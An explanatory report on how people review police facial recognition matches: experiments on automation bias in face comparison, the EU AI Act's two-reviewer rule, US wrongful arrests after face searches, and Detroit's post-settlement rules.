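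Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, asked both groups to rate each pair of faces on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. When combining a person's answer with an algorithm's, a rating of "probably the same" is easier to weigh than a stream of confident answers. Both groups had some insight into how accurate they were, but the confidence of the members of the public whom Carragher and colleagues tested had no significant relation to their scores.

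### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

An early experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), showed people pairs of faces, each with a label that supposedly came from a face recognition system. The label was right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the other 20%. People were more accurate when the label was right than when it was wrong or unresolved. The researchers suggested that labels might distract people from the faces.

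Howard and colleagues tested that explanation on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 of them for mistakes on pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs of strangers on paper. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers and "different people" for the other half. Some of these volunteers believed that the labels came from a computer, and others believed that they came from a person.

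To tell distraction from bias, the researchers used signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they also call "same". The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two measures follow:

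d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion (c) is how much resemblance they require before they answer "same". Distraction would lower d′. If the label made people readier to answer "same" but they still saw the faces clearly, c would be lower.

| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" (H) | Different-person pairs called "same" (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
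|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion (how readily they judged a pair to be the same person) but had no clear effect on their sensitivity (how well they distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs). Volunteers judged 25% of the different-person pairs to be the same person under a "same" label, against 17% under a "different" label. The average rating shifted by a modest 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, but a small shift can change the answer on an uncertain pair. It made no difference whether volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a person, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's identifications. So this looks more like the ordinary influence of a prior opinion than special deference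 to machines.

In that experiment the labels were right only half the time, much less often than a modern algorithm. It also could not show whether people do better with a good system than the system does alone. Carragher and Hancock addressed this in five experiments with people recruited online in Britain. Participants first judged 84 pairs by themselves. They then judged another 84 with the computer's answer shown on the screen, and the researchers asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong. Control groups did the second half without help and did not improve.

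The real algorithm behind the simulated one got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers had to plant errors, usually on the pairs that the algorithm had found closest. They varied the number of errors, how obvious the errors were and what people knew about the system.

| Version of the system | Participants | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate, answer only | 53 | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
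| Highly accurate, with similarity score | 48 | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Fairly accurate, accuracy disclosed | 45 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Fairly accurate, accuracy not disclosed | 52 | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor, accuracy disclosed | 46 | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor, accuracy not disclosed | 49 | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Errors on pairs easy for people | 38 | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs hard for people | 47 | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

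All of the accurate systems helped participants a lot, with gains of 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations. But participants using each system did worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers, even when they knew it was right 97.6% of the time, and left some of its errors uncorrected. In the first experiment, when the system wrongly identified two different people as the same person, participants were about 15 points less accurate than they were without the system. This figure is rough because it is based on only two such pairs.

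The system with easy errors was the fairest test of the argument for human oversight, because it made mistakes only on pairs that about nine in ten people could judge correctly unaided. The researchers expected people to correct these mistakes and outperform the system, but they did not. People were less accurate on those pairs when they saw the system's wrong answer, and they again overruled correct answers on other pairs.

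However, the poor system barely affected participants' scores, even when they did not know how poor it was. They seem to have noticed that it kept making mistakes, rather than simply trusting it. An investigator would find such mistakes harder to notice, because it can take months to learn whether a lead was right, if anyone ever finds out.

### Trust and its costs

In a later study, Carragher and colleagues asked whether people who trust the software use it better. They tested 160 Americans on 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with a system that was 95% accurate. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the system's help, but was again lower than the system's own accuracy.

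The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system made a median gain of 10 points, against 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But the trusting group was worse at catching the system's errors, of which there were two in each set. Both groups had judged about 78% of the pairs it got wrong correctly when they worked without its answers. With the wrong answers on the screen, the trusting group got 53% right and the other group 67%. Trust therefore raised people's scores mainly by making them accept more answers that happened to be correct.

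Fifteen people scored 100% with the system's help. They and the others who scored at least as high as the system tended to be better than average at matching faces already, and high scorers generally trusted the software more. These results are not yet a firm basis for recruiting similar reviewers, because the researchers identified the high scorers after the test, and with only two errors to catch, some of them may have been lucky. A second test would show whether the same people scored highest again.

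Eight participants scored exactly 95% by accepting all of the system's answers. Another eight got the same score by correcting the system's two errors but also overruling two of its correct answers. A police manager who looked only at the scores would rate both groups equally, although the first group had added nothing to the software's output.

### Scores and biographies beside a candidate

Stewart and Kukucka's experiment resembled a police search more closely. They gave 149 Americans two tasks, each with a surveillance image of a real suspect and images of three candidates. The candidates were presumably innocent, because the researchers had found them through an ordinary online image search. Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the suspect and then chose one of them or none.

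In the first task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The face with a score of 98 got an average similarity rating of 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for the face with 90 and 3.20 for the face with 84. But the scores had no visible effect on whom people chose. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, about a third chose each candidate.

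The second task replaced the scores with random biographical details. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had served in the military, and the third had been in prison at the time of the robbery. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with the criminal past. Slightly more people chose the man in prison (26.2%) than the veteran, even though the man in prison could not have committed the robbery.

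Only 21 of the experiment's 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on an attention check, and many may not have noticed that the prison sentence was an alibi. The biographical task used Black faces and the score task White ones, while most participants were White, so the difference between the two results could come from the race of the faces. Each task also used a single set of photographs. The result is a reason to keep criminal records away from the person comparing faces, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a police office.

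A criminal record may still be relevant to the investigation, and the detective can consider it with the other evidence after the comparison. If the analyst has already let it influence the comparison, the detective will count it twice, once as a record and once as part of an apparent facial match. Somebody should check the alibi before anyone compares the man's face with the suspect's, because an alibi rules him out however alike they look.

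All these influence experiments tested members of the public. Professionals may take more care, and examiners are clearly better at the task, but being more accurate does not necessarily make someone harder to influence. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 experiment in which misleading information at a mock crime scene affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. According to a US government report they also cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Many actual users may therefore be more like untrained volunteers than forensic examiners.

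### When two judgements are better than one

Phillips and colleagues found that a person and an algorithm could do better together, while in Carragher and Hancock's experiments people working with an algorithm scored lower than the algorithm alone. The two results are compatible because the studies combined the judgements differently. Phillips and colleagues collected each judgement separately and merged them afterwards, which researchers call fusion. Carragher and Hancock showed people the algorithm's answer and let them make the final decision.

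Fusing a person's judgement with an algorithm's takes more than a yes or no from each. If an algorithm is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, and neither gives any sign of confidence, the best policy is to follow the algorithm whenever they disagree, so the person adds nothing. The person becomes useful when the algorithm's score shows which of its answers are doubtful.

In an invented example, an algorithm judges 1,000 pairs of faces. On 900 of them its score is far from the threshold, and it gets 890 right. On the other 100 its score is close to the threshold, and it gets only 60 right, for a total of 950 correct answers. A person who judges the 100 doubtful pairs without seeing the algorithm's answers gets 75 right. Using the algorithm for the clear pairs and the person for the doubtful ones gives 890 + 75, or 965 correct answers.

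Next, suppose the person reviews all 1,000 pairs with the algorithm's answers on the screen. On the doubtful pairs, the person now keeps 54 of the 60 correct answers and fixes 16 of the 40 errors, which gives 70 correct. On the clear pairs, the person overrules 40 correct answers and fixes five of the ten errors, which gives 855 correct. The total is 925, fewer than the algorithm gets right alone.

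Most of that loss comes from the person overruling correct answers on the clear pairs. On the doubtful pairs, seeing the algorithm's answers reduces the number the person gets right only from 75 to 70. If the person saw the answers but could decide only the doubtful pairs, the total would still be 960. In this example, hiding the algorithm's answers helps, but limiting when the person can overrule them helps more.

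The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, e the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overrules. The final accuracy is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)e,

and the reviewer improves on the algorithm only if o is smaller than e(1 − a)/a.

The averages from the study of trust show how hard this is. The system got 38 of 40 answers right. On average, people fixed about 1.1 of the two errors and overruled about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers, or roughly 7%. To be as accurate as the system alone, they could have overruled no more than about 3%. If an algorithm were 99.9% accurate, a reviewer who caught the same share of errors could overrule only about one correct answer in 1,800 without doing worse than the algorithm alone.

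Human review can still be useful in an investigation. The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but police may reasonably accept several missed leads to avoid one wrongful arrest. A real search also produces many more false matches than a one-to-one test with good photographs, so a reviewer has more errors to catch.

Combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's works best when the two make different mistakes. Carragher and Hancock found that people and the real algorithm tended to have difficulty with the same pairs, which makes the algorithm's errors harder to catch. The overlap was stronger when both photographs showed the same person than when they showed different people. In a police search, the errors are even harder to catch, because the software has picked every candidate for resembling the probe.

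This suggests choosing reviewers who do well where the software does badly. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes one such test, with 53 pairs of selfies and passport photographs on which algorithms had performed especially poorly. The study also used a version of the eight-face list. A force that used tests like these would at least know that the staff it selected could contribute something the algorithm could not.

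### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on a second person instead of fusion. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face, but not one-to-one checks that somebody is who he claims to be. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it that year.

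The value of the second person depends on the two judging the faces separately. The invented analyst from the first section accepted 90% of true matches and 30% of lookalikes, which raised the share of correct leads from 43% to 69% in a case where the offender was probably not on file. If a second analyst with the same ability judges the faces independently, and both must agree, the share rises to 87%, but the two together accept only 81% of the true matches.

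Suppose instead that the second analyst knows the first one's answer and mostly goes along with it, accepting 95% of the true matches that the first accepted and 80% of the lookalikes. The share of correct leads then rises only from 69% to 73%. This could realistically happen, since in the experiment by Howard and colleagues a label from a person swayed volunteers as much as a label from a computer. Even analysts working independently would probably fall short of 87%, because a very good lookalike may mislead both of them, as with fingerprints.

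The Act does not explicitly require the second reviewer to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, or either reviewer to look at the faces before seeing the software's score. Stewart and Kukucka recommend both measures, which are similar to the remedies for fingerprint searches. A country could comply with the Act by adopting them or by having two officers click "confirm" one after the other on the same screen. The evidence suggests that the results would be very different.

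The requirement of competence and training is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the passport studies, work experience did not predict accuracy, and reviewers with a little training did no better than students. Testing reviewers would be a better guide to their accuracy. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* took this approach at the Australian Passport Office to examine which staff should review candidate lists and how to select them. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to routine lists to measure how often staff find them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot be the offender, such as someone who died before the crime. A police force could use both methods to estimate how often its own reviewers accept true matches and lookalikes.

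The requirement for two people does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore drop the second check for some or all police searches because it takes too much staff time. A more selective exemption would let one person discard poor candidates and require a second, independent review only before officers approach or arrest somebody. Most searches would then need no extra staff, and the second reviewer would still see the cases in which a mistake does the most harm. However, as in fingerprint verification, the second reviewer could infer the first reviewer's conclusion from being asked to review the case.

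## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 15 people because of false face matches, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of them in court. The officers in these cases had days or months to look for other evidence, whereas volunteers in the laboratory experiments had little more than the faces to go on. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first to become public, and his lawsuit produced an unusually full set of police records and sworn testimony.

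### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

Williams's lawyers gave his version of events in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the defendants had to answer paragraph by paragraph. In its *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023), the City of Detroit admitted several key facts. It denied most of the rest, usually in a stock phrase that does not show which part of a paragraph it disputed.

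Both sides agree that a camera recorded somebody stealing watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit on 2 October 2018, but they disagree about the quality of the footage. Williams's lawyers described a dim, distant face, turned away from the camera and shaded by a baseball cap. The city denied this, and denied that its former police chief had publicly called the image blurry. Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert on eyewitness identification who examined the case for the lawsuit, also described a hat that partly hid the man's face and left it badly lit (*Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera*, 2024).

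A detective asked for a face search five months after the theft, and a Detroit analyst forwarded his request to the Michigan State Police. The state's database included driving licence photographs, so it covered many people who had never been arrested. The software returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained state examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked Williams from them. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips and cheeks, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). When software selects hundreds of faces for their likeness to a thief, some innocent man among them will probably share several such features.

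On 11 March 2019 the state police sent Detroit a report that named Williams as an investigative lead. A notice in capital letters warned that the document was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest. The report contained no similarity score and no other candidates, and Detroit police asked for neither. The city admitted all of these facts.

According to the complaint, the software matched an expired licence photograph of Williams, but his current one, also on file, did not come up as a likely match. The city said it did not know whether this was true. If it was, the missing match should have raised doubts. Suppose the software returns a second photograph of the right man 80% of the time and a second photograph of a lookalike 40% of the time (both figures are invented). The second photograph is then missing in 20% of correct matches and 60% of false ones, so its absence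 cuts the odds that the man is the thief to a third of what they were.

The detective who took over the case, Donald Bussa, tried to show a photo line-up to people who had been in the shop, but Shinola told him that it did not want to force its employees to appear in court. He instead showed the line-up to a contractor who handled loss prevention for the company, and she picked Williams. The city admitted these facts. According to the complaint, she had seen the thief only on the video, a detective had already told her about the face match, and she compared the line-up photographs with a still from the same footage. If that is right, she was repeating Coulson's comparison with less training, and the line-up did not test anybody's memory.

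Bussa then asked for an arrest warrant. Williams's lawyers say he reported a facial recognition "hit" and an identification by the contractor, but left out that she was not an eyewitness and that the image was poor. The city denied that the request was misleading. The lawyers also say that the supervisor who approved it worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. A magistrate issued the warrant in August 2019. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

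Williams says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and that Bussa never tried to find out where he was. By his account, an examiner, a detective, a contractor, a supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate all had a chance to stop the case, but the evidence they had came from the same few seconds of video. Without admitting liability, the city later paid him $300,000, as reported in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

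### Why a line-up adds little after a face search

In a photo line-up, a witness views the suspect's picture among those of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The line-up works best when something other than his appearance, such as a phone record or a tip, led the police to the suspect. If they have the wrong man, he should look no more like the offender than the fillers do, so the witness has no particular reason to pick him.

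A face search removes that protection because the software selects the suspect for looking like the offender. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told the Post that the two may look so alike that many people could not tell them apart, so witnesses will of course pick the suspect.

The effect on the strength of the evidence can be calculated by multiplying odds:

odds after the pick = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one).

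Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. If the witness picks an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 60 ÷ 5, or 12. If the innocent suspect looks like the culprit and the witness picks him 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The table applies these invented figures to the unfavourable search from the first section, in which 43% of leads were right.

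| How police found the suspect | Innocent suspect picked | Pick multiplies the odds by | Chance of guilt before | After a pick | After no pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | 5% | 12 | 43% | 90% | 24% |
| Face search | 40% | 1.5 | 43% | 53% | 33% |

A detective who treats both picks alike will believe he is 90% likely to be right when his chance is little better than even. If a second witness also picks the lookalike, the two picks together would multiply the odds by only 2.25 if they are independent, and by less if the same resemblance misleads both witnesses.

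One possible remedy is to use other faces from the candidate list as fillers, so that the suspect no longer stands out. If all six people in a lineup look like the offender, and witnesses pick somebody 60% of the time when the culprit is absent, an innocent suspect's chance of being picked falls to about 10%. But the real culprit would also be harder to recognise, and a witness who picked another lookalike might start a new false lead. Detroit's current rules advise against such fillers.

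Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida followed this pattern. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to Dillon's lawsuit, police ran the search with grainy pictures that an officer had taken with his phone of the security footage on a screen. The software identified Dillon with 93 percent confidence, according to a police report cited in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The 93 percent was presumably a similarity score rather than a probability. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a photo line-up.

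Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and told police in December 2023 that he had nothing to do with the crime. According to his lawsuit, a restaurant manager had described the offender as a regular customer, and a search of licence plate readers found no sign of Dillon's vehicles near the town. His lawyers say police left both details out of their warrant application and never asked McDonald's for the account or payment records for the order the offender was collecting, which might have identified him. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day. The claims about the investigation are still allegations, and the sheriff's office whose employee ran the facial recognition search declined to comment, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

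The officers who run a line-up can weaken it further. Detectives in the St Louis area ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask who had helped beat a security guard. The search returned Christopher Gatlin as one of the candidates, and they put him in a line-up. The guard had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. Body-camera footage shows him first pointing to another man, then switching to Gatlin after an officer urged him to imagine the men in a hat. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

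The central facts of this case do not depend on Gatlin's account. A judge watched the footage and excluded the identification, and the lead detective, asked in court whether his method was reliable, said he did not believe it was. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. An identification obtained this way barely changes the probability that the suspect is guilty, because the officers might have steered the guard towards any suspect they showed him.

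### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. Height and weight are useful checks because the software compares only faces. An innocent lookalike may have a very different build from the offender, so a large difference is strong evidence that he is the wrong person. Yu and Wessler list other visible differences that police overlooked. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking.

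Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a 2019 robbery based on a facial recognition search. The Post found in court documents that they had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that pointed to somebody else. Yu and Wessler say that police did not wait for the test results. The town settled Parks's lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective relied on a search with Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition program, and had no transactions, records or witnesses to connect her with the thefts, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She lived about 1,200 miles away, so checking her bank and phone records would have been an obvious first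 step. Prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve, after she had spent more than five months in custody. She says she lost her home, car and belongings during that time.

Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. This comes from Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News account of the lawsuit, so it needs some caution. If this is accurate, two forces had the same output from the same program, but only one force's investigation led to an arrest. In March 2026, the city of Fargo acknowledged errors in the investigation.

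A lead can also look stronger as it passes from one organisation to another. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a woman suspected of fraud to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties were told only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, according to Yu and Wessler. Detectives there may not have known about the search, and they had no way to judge it. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

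Private companies also run facial recognition searches. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). Police rules on who may run a search, and how, do little good if the search takes place outside the force.

### The right face and the wrong man

The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* describes the case of a Florida supermarket manager it calls Nick. In May 2025, a man on a dating app tried to arrange sex with an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl, and sent two photographs. Investigators told Nick that they had identified him from the photographs with facial recognition. The photographs did show Nick, but the man in the chat had taken them from the internet to impersonate him, so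 more accurate facial recognition would not have helped Nick.

The Trib found no sign in court documents that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office did any other investigative work before arresting Nick. The photographs did not match the account's profile picture. According to the Trib, account and phone data would have led to a man with a conviction for the same kind of offence. The sheriff's office did not answer the Trib's questions. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but by then the case had cost Nick $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages, and a court had ordered him to live apart from his two young children.

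Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 after facial recognition identified him as a man on a bank's security footage. The match was correct, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The Post reports that Vernau was cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500 on the same day that somebody else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. Police held him for three days. His lawyer says they never checked the time of the transaction.

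A face search can at best establish who is in a picture. Police still have to show that this person committed the crime. That step is easy to overlook when the picture comes from a camera above the till, but a picture the suspect supplied may show someone else. Lipps's lawsuit says police searched with the photograph on a fake identity card. The same problem may have arisen in her case, since a thief can put another person's photograph on a forged card.

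### Counting the wrongful arrests

The Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to judge. Fifteen of the remaining 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them with the crime, in most cases against their own policies. Officers had relied on their own comparison of the faces or on a line-up, and one police report described a match as "100%".

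The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments that made at least one arrest without corroboration, so it is not an error rate. A department with one such arrest counts the same as one with 50. An arrest without corroboration may also catch the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four people whom police had arrested this way. One had pleaded guilty, and the other three still had cases pending. The departments that kept and released detailed records may also be better or worse than the rest.

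The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025, and the ACLU had counted 15 by June 2026. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University put the number at 16 or more that September, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The totals depend partly on definitions. The Post included Vernau, but Yu and Wessler do not list him, presumably because the software recognised him correctly.

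Calculating a rate from any of these counts requires knowing how many arrests followed face searches. The 15 cases would be 1% of 1,500 arrests but 0.01% of 150,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because most departments do not have to report their use of the software and few keep records of it. Searches that find nobody usually leave no public trace. Many successful searches also leave none, because police often do not disclose them to the public or the defendant. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, since some people whose charges were dropped may never have learned that the software had produced their names.

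Seven of the Post's eight cases involved Black people. Federal tests in 2019 found that some algorithms were up to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black or Asian people as two white men, although the best recent ones show very small differences, according to Biometric Update. Biased software may explain part of the pattern. If Black people are also overrepresented in a police force's collection of arrest photographs, searches will return more Black lookalikes even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. The known cases are too few, and discovered too haphazardly, to separate these causes.

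### What face searches have helped to solve

Police credit facial recognition with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, one of its better documented uses. The case also shows how investigators can test such leads. The Post reports that federal investigators gathered phone location data, social media posts and a great deal of other evidence, and that the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. Not all of those convictions can be attributed to the software, but police have few other tools for identifying strangers in video of a crowd.

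Supporters can also argue that 15 known wrongful arrests in about seven years may be a small number given how widely facial recognition is used. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its program. According to the Trib, Florida's shared system alone serves 221 agencies and holds about 15 million arrest photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that most wrongful arrests are known, which is doubtful given the lack of disclosure.

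A fair comparison would also include the mistakes police make without the software. The Post cites a national database in which 986 exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness. A face search could reduce such mistakes if it replaces a vague description with a name that detectives then check properly. In many of the wrongful arrests, however, police added the face search to a witness identification and treated the two as independent evidence, which combined the weaknesses of both.

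Most of the mistakes in these cases came from not checking the match. The Post concluded that ordinary police work, such as checking an alibi, could probably have ruled out most of the eight people before they were arrested. That is a good argument for keeping the tool and changing the procedure around it. There is less reason to expect police to follow the new procedure, because nearly all of these forces already had a rule or a printed warning against relying on the match.

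### Detroit's rules after the settlement

Detroit agreed to some of the most detailed rules in the country when it settled with Williams. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out these rules, and the table compares them with what happened to Williams.

| Stage | Williams's case | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
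| Crime | Shoplifting | Searches only for murder and other homicides, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion |
| Image | Dim and partly hidden, according to his lawyers | The examiner describes its quality and refuses an unsuitable image |
| Analyst's report | No score and no other candidates | A second examiner and a supervisor approve the lead, and the report lists flaws in the image and other photographs of the candidate on file |
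| Line-up | A contractor who, his lawyers say, had seen only the video | Only for people who saw the suspect in person, and only after police have independent evidence against him |
| Warrant | Face match and line-up | Further independent evidence and the approval of two commanders |

The officer who shows the line-up must not know which person is the suspect and must present the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the face search, and the line-up may not include the photograph that the software found. These measures reduce the influence of the police on the witness, but an innocent suspect found by the software may still look like the culprit. The rule that forbids a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up is therefore more important. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a line-up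 that follows directly from a search "rigged".

Woodruff's arrest suggests why that rule was necessary. By 2023 Detroit already limited searches to serious crimes and told officers that a result was only a lead. The police had also introduced three separate sign-offs after Williams's arrest, according to a statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). These measures did not protect Woodruff, because the crime was serious enough to qualify and a witness picked her from a line-up after the search.

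The report form records how many candidates the software returned but still omits their names and scores, so a later reader cannot tell whether the person police pursued scored well above the others or about the same. The rules also leave officers to judge what counts as independent evidence. In a case like Nick's, a detective might count the messages, since they came from the account that had sent his photographs. The messages would prove that somebody committed a crime, but they would not connect Nick to it.

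The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches from 2017 to August 2023. Police had to tell the prosecutor about any they found that rested only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. An officer who breaks the face search policy can be dismissed.

Detroit police ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. Biometric Update attributes part of the fall to the settlement. This is plausible, but the decline began earlier, and bad publicity may also have discouraged detectives. One of the city's police commissioners welcomed the low number and said the tool should be a last resort.

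Nobody has shown that the new rules prevent wrongful arrests. Detroit had three known cases between 2019 and 2023. If police ran about 100 searches a year then, and each search carried the same risk, nine searches a year would have produced a known wrongful arrest only about once in 20 years even under the old rules. It is also unclear what the city lost by searching less. Some of the 91 searches that police ran in 2023 but would not run today might have identified a robber or a killer, and others might have led to another wrongful arrest like Porcha Woodruff's. To find out, somebody would have to follow each lead to the end of the case. The rules require an annual report on how many investigations the technology helped, which would be a start if it also recorded the leads that proved wrong.

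### Disclosure to the defence and state law

Defendants often have to find out for themselves that police used a face search. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote that he "has been identified" without explaining how. His lawyer happened to notice a mention of facial recognition in a police report, then spent months learning how it worked. An earlier Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases found that police and prosecutors routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update.

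US prosecutors have a constitutional duty to hand over evidence that could help the defence, but they do not always treat a face search as such evidence. In *New Jersey v. Arteaga* (2023), a state appeals court ruled that they should have done so in the case of a man accused of robbery. New York police had suggested him as a suspect after a face search, and witnesses had then picked him from photo line-ups. The court ordered prosecutors to give his lawyers information about the software, its error rates and how the analyst had used it. The line-ups were the evidence the jury would hear, and the defence could not show why they were weak without explaining how the police had chosen their suspect.

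Detroit's rules stop slightly short of requiring disclosure to the defence. The settlement's text only requires police to send their search reports to the prosecutor when they bring charges, although Michigan Public reported that it obliges both police and prosecutors to inform defence lawyers. The ACLU wrote more cautiously in its summary that the information "may be available" to the defence. The prosecutor was not a party to the lawsuit. A disclosure rule also cannot help if officers never record the search.

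The Post found in January 2025 that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. Maryland's law, described in the first section, is one example. Indiana has gone further on arrests and now restricts warrants based on a face match and a line-up much as Detroit does, according to Yu and Wessler. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use altogether, but bans can be easy to evade. The Post found that police in Austin and San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, according to the Online News Association's *Arrested by AI*. A city would miss these searches if it counted only those run by its own police.

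Federal courts are starting to decide whether police can arrest somebody on a facial recognition match alone. In November 2026 a judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud. He could show that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from lawsuits.

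The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether the detective broke the law or what counts as corroboration, which is the harder question. *Woodruff v. Oliver*, an ACLU brief supporting Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit, argued that her face match and the line-up that followed it did not give police probable cause. A court that accepted this argument would rule out far more arrests than one that objected only when police had no evidence besides the match.

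## Facial recognition searches by police in England and Wales

Every police force in England and Wales can search the same collection of custody photographs in the Police National Database, whereas American police departments search many different face databases under many different rules. The Home Office expects all forces to check their search results in the same way, and in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how well those checks work.

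### The two human checks

The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes how police try to identify someone in footage from a street camera, phone or doorbell. The investigator sends the image to a trained operator, who runs the search and looks through the photographs that the software returns. If one seems to show the same person, the operator passes it to the investigator, who compares the faces again. According to the Home Office, police must always look for corroboration before acting on a match.

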